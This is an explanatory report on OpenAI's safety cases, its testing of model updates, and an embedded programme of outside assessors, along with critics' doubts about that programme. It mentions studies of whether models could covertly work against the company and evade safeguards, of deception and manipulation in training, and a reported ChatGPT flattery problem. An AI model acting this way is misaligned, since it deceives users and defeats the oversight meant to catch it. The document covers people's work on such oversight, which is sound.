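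OpenAI wants to base launch decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptable. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

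These stages fit a new frontier model better than a minor update. An update to a model already in public use doesn't obviously cross either boundary, because the model is in its final stage both before and after the change. OpenAI does test some updates thoroughly. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, a safety report on a revision between major versions, includes tests of disallowed content and mental health and, for the first time, dedicated tests of behaviour with under-18s. That is more than SB 53 or the EU code would require for everyday harms. But OpenAI decides which updates to test this way, and it may run none of these tests after a change to the system prompt or to the way the model is served.

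#### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to take part.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

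Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI will not pay them. They can examine a handful of models, some internal tests and many transcripts from training. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what they get. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from the public report, which may not include results on unreleased models. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete version.

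Under these terms, Transluce can take its findings to people who can stop a launch, but it cannot stop one itself. It also has more freedom to share findings about models that are already public. If it discovered a serious fault in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the model's future users.

Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out problems that outsiders have overlooked. In April 2025, the most specific warning about ChatGPT's flattery was reportedly in a Slack channel rather than in any test result. OpenAI replied that no standards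 exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil the promise.

The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they mostly won't cover the regular updates to ChatGPT's everyday models. Transluce's work comes closest to covering them, because it will judge how well OpenAI's post-training tests detect deception and manipulation, and weaknesses in those tests could affect later updates too. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.
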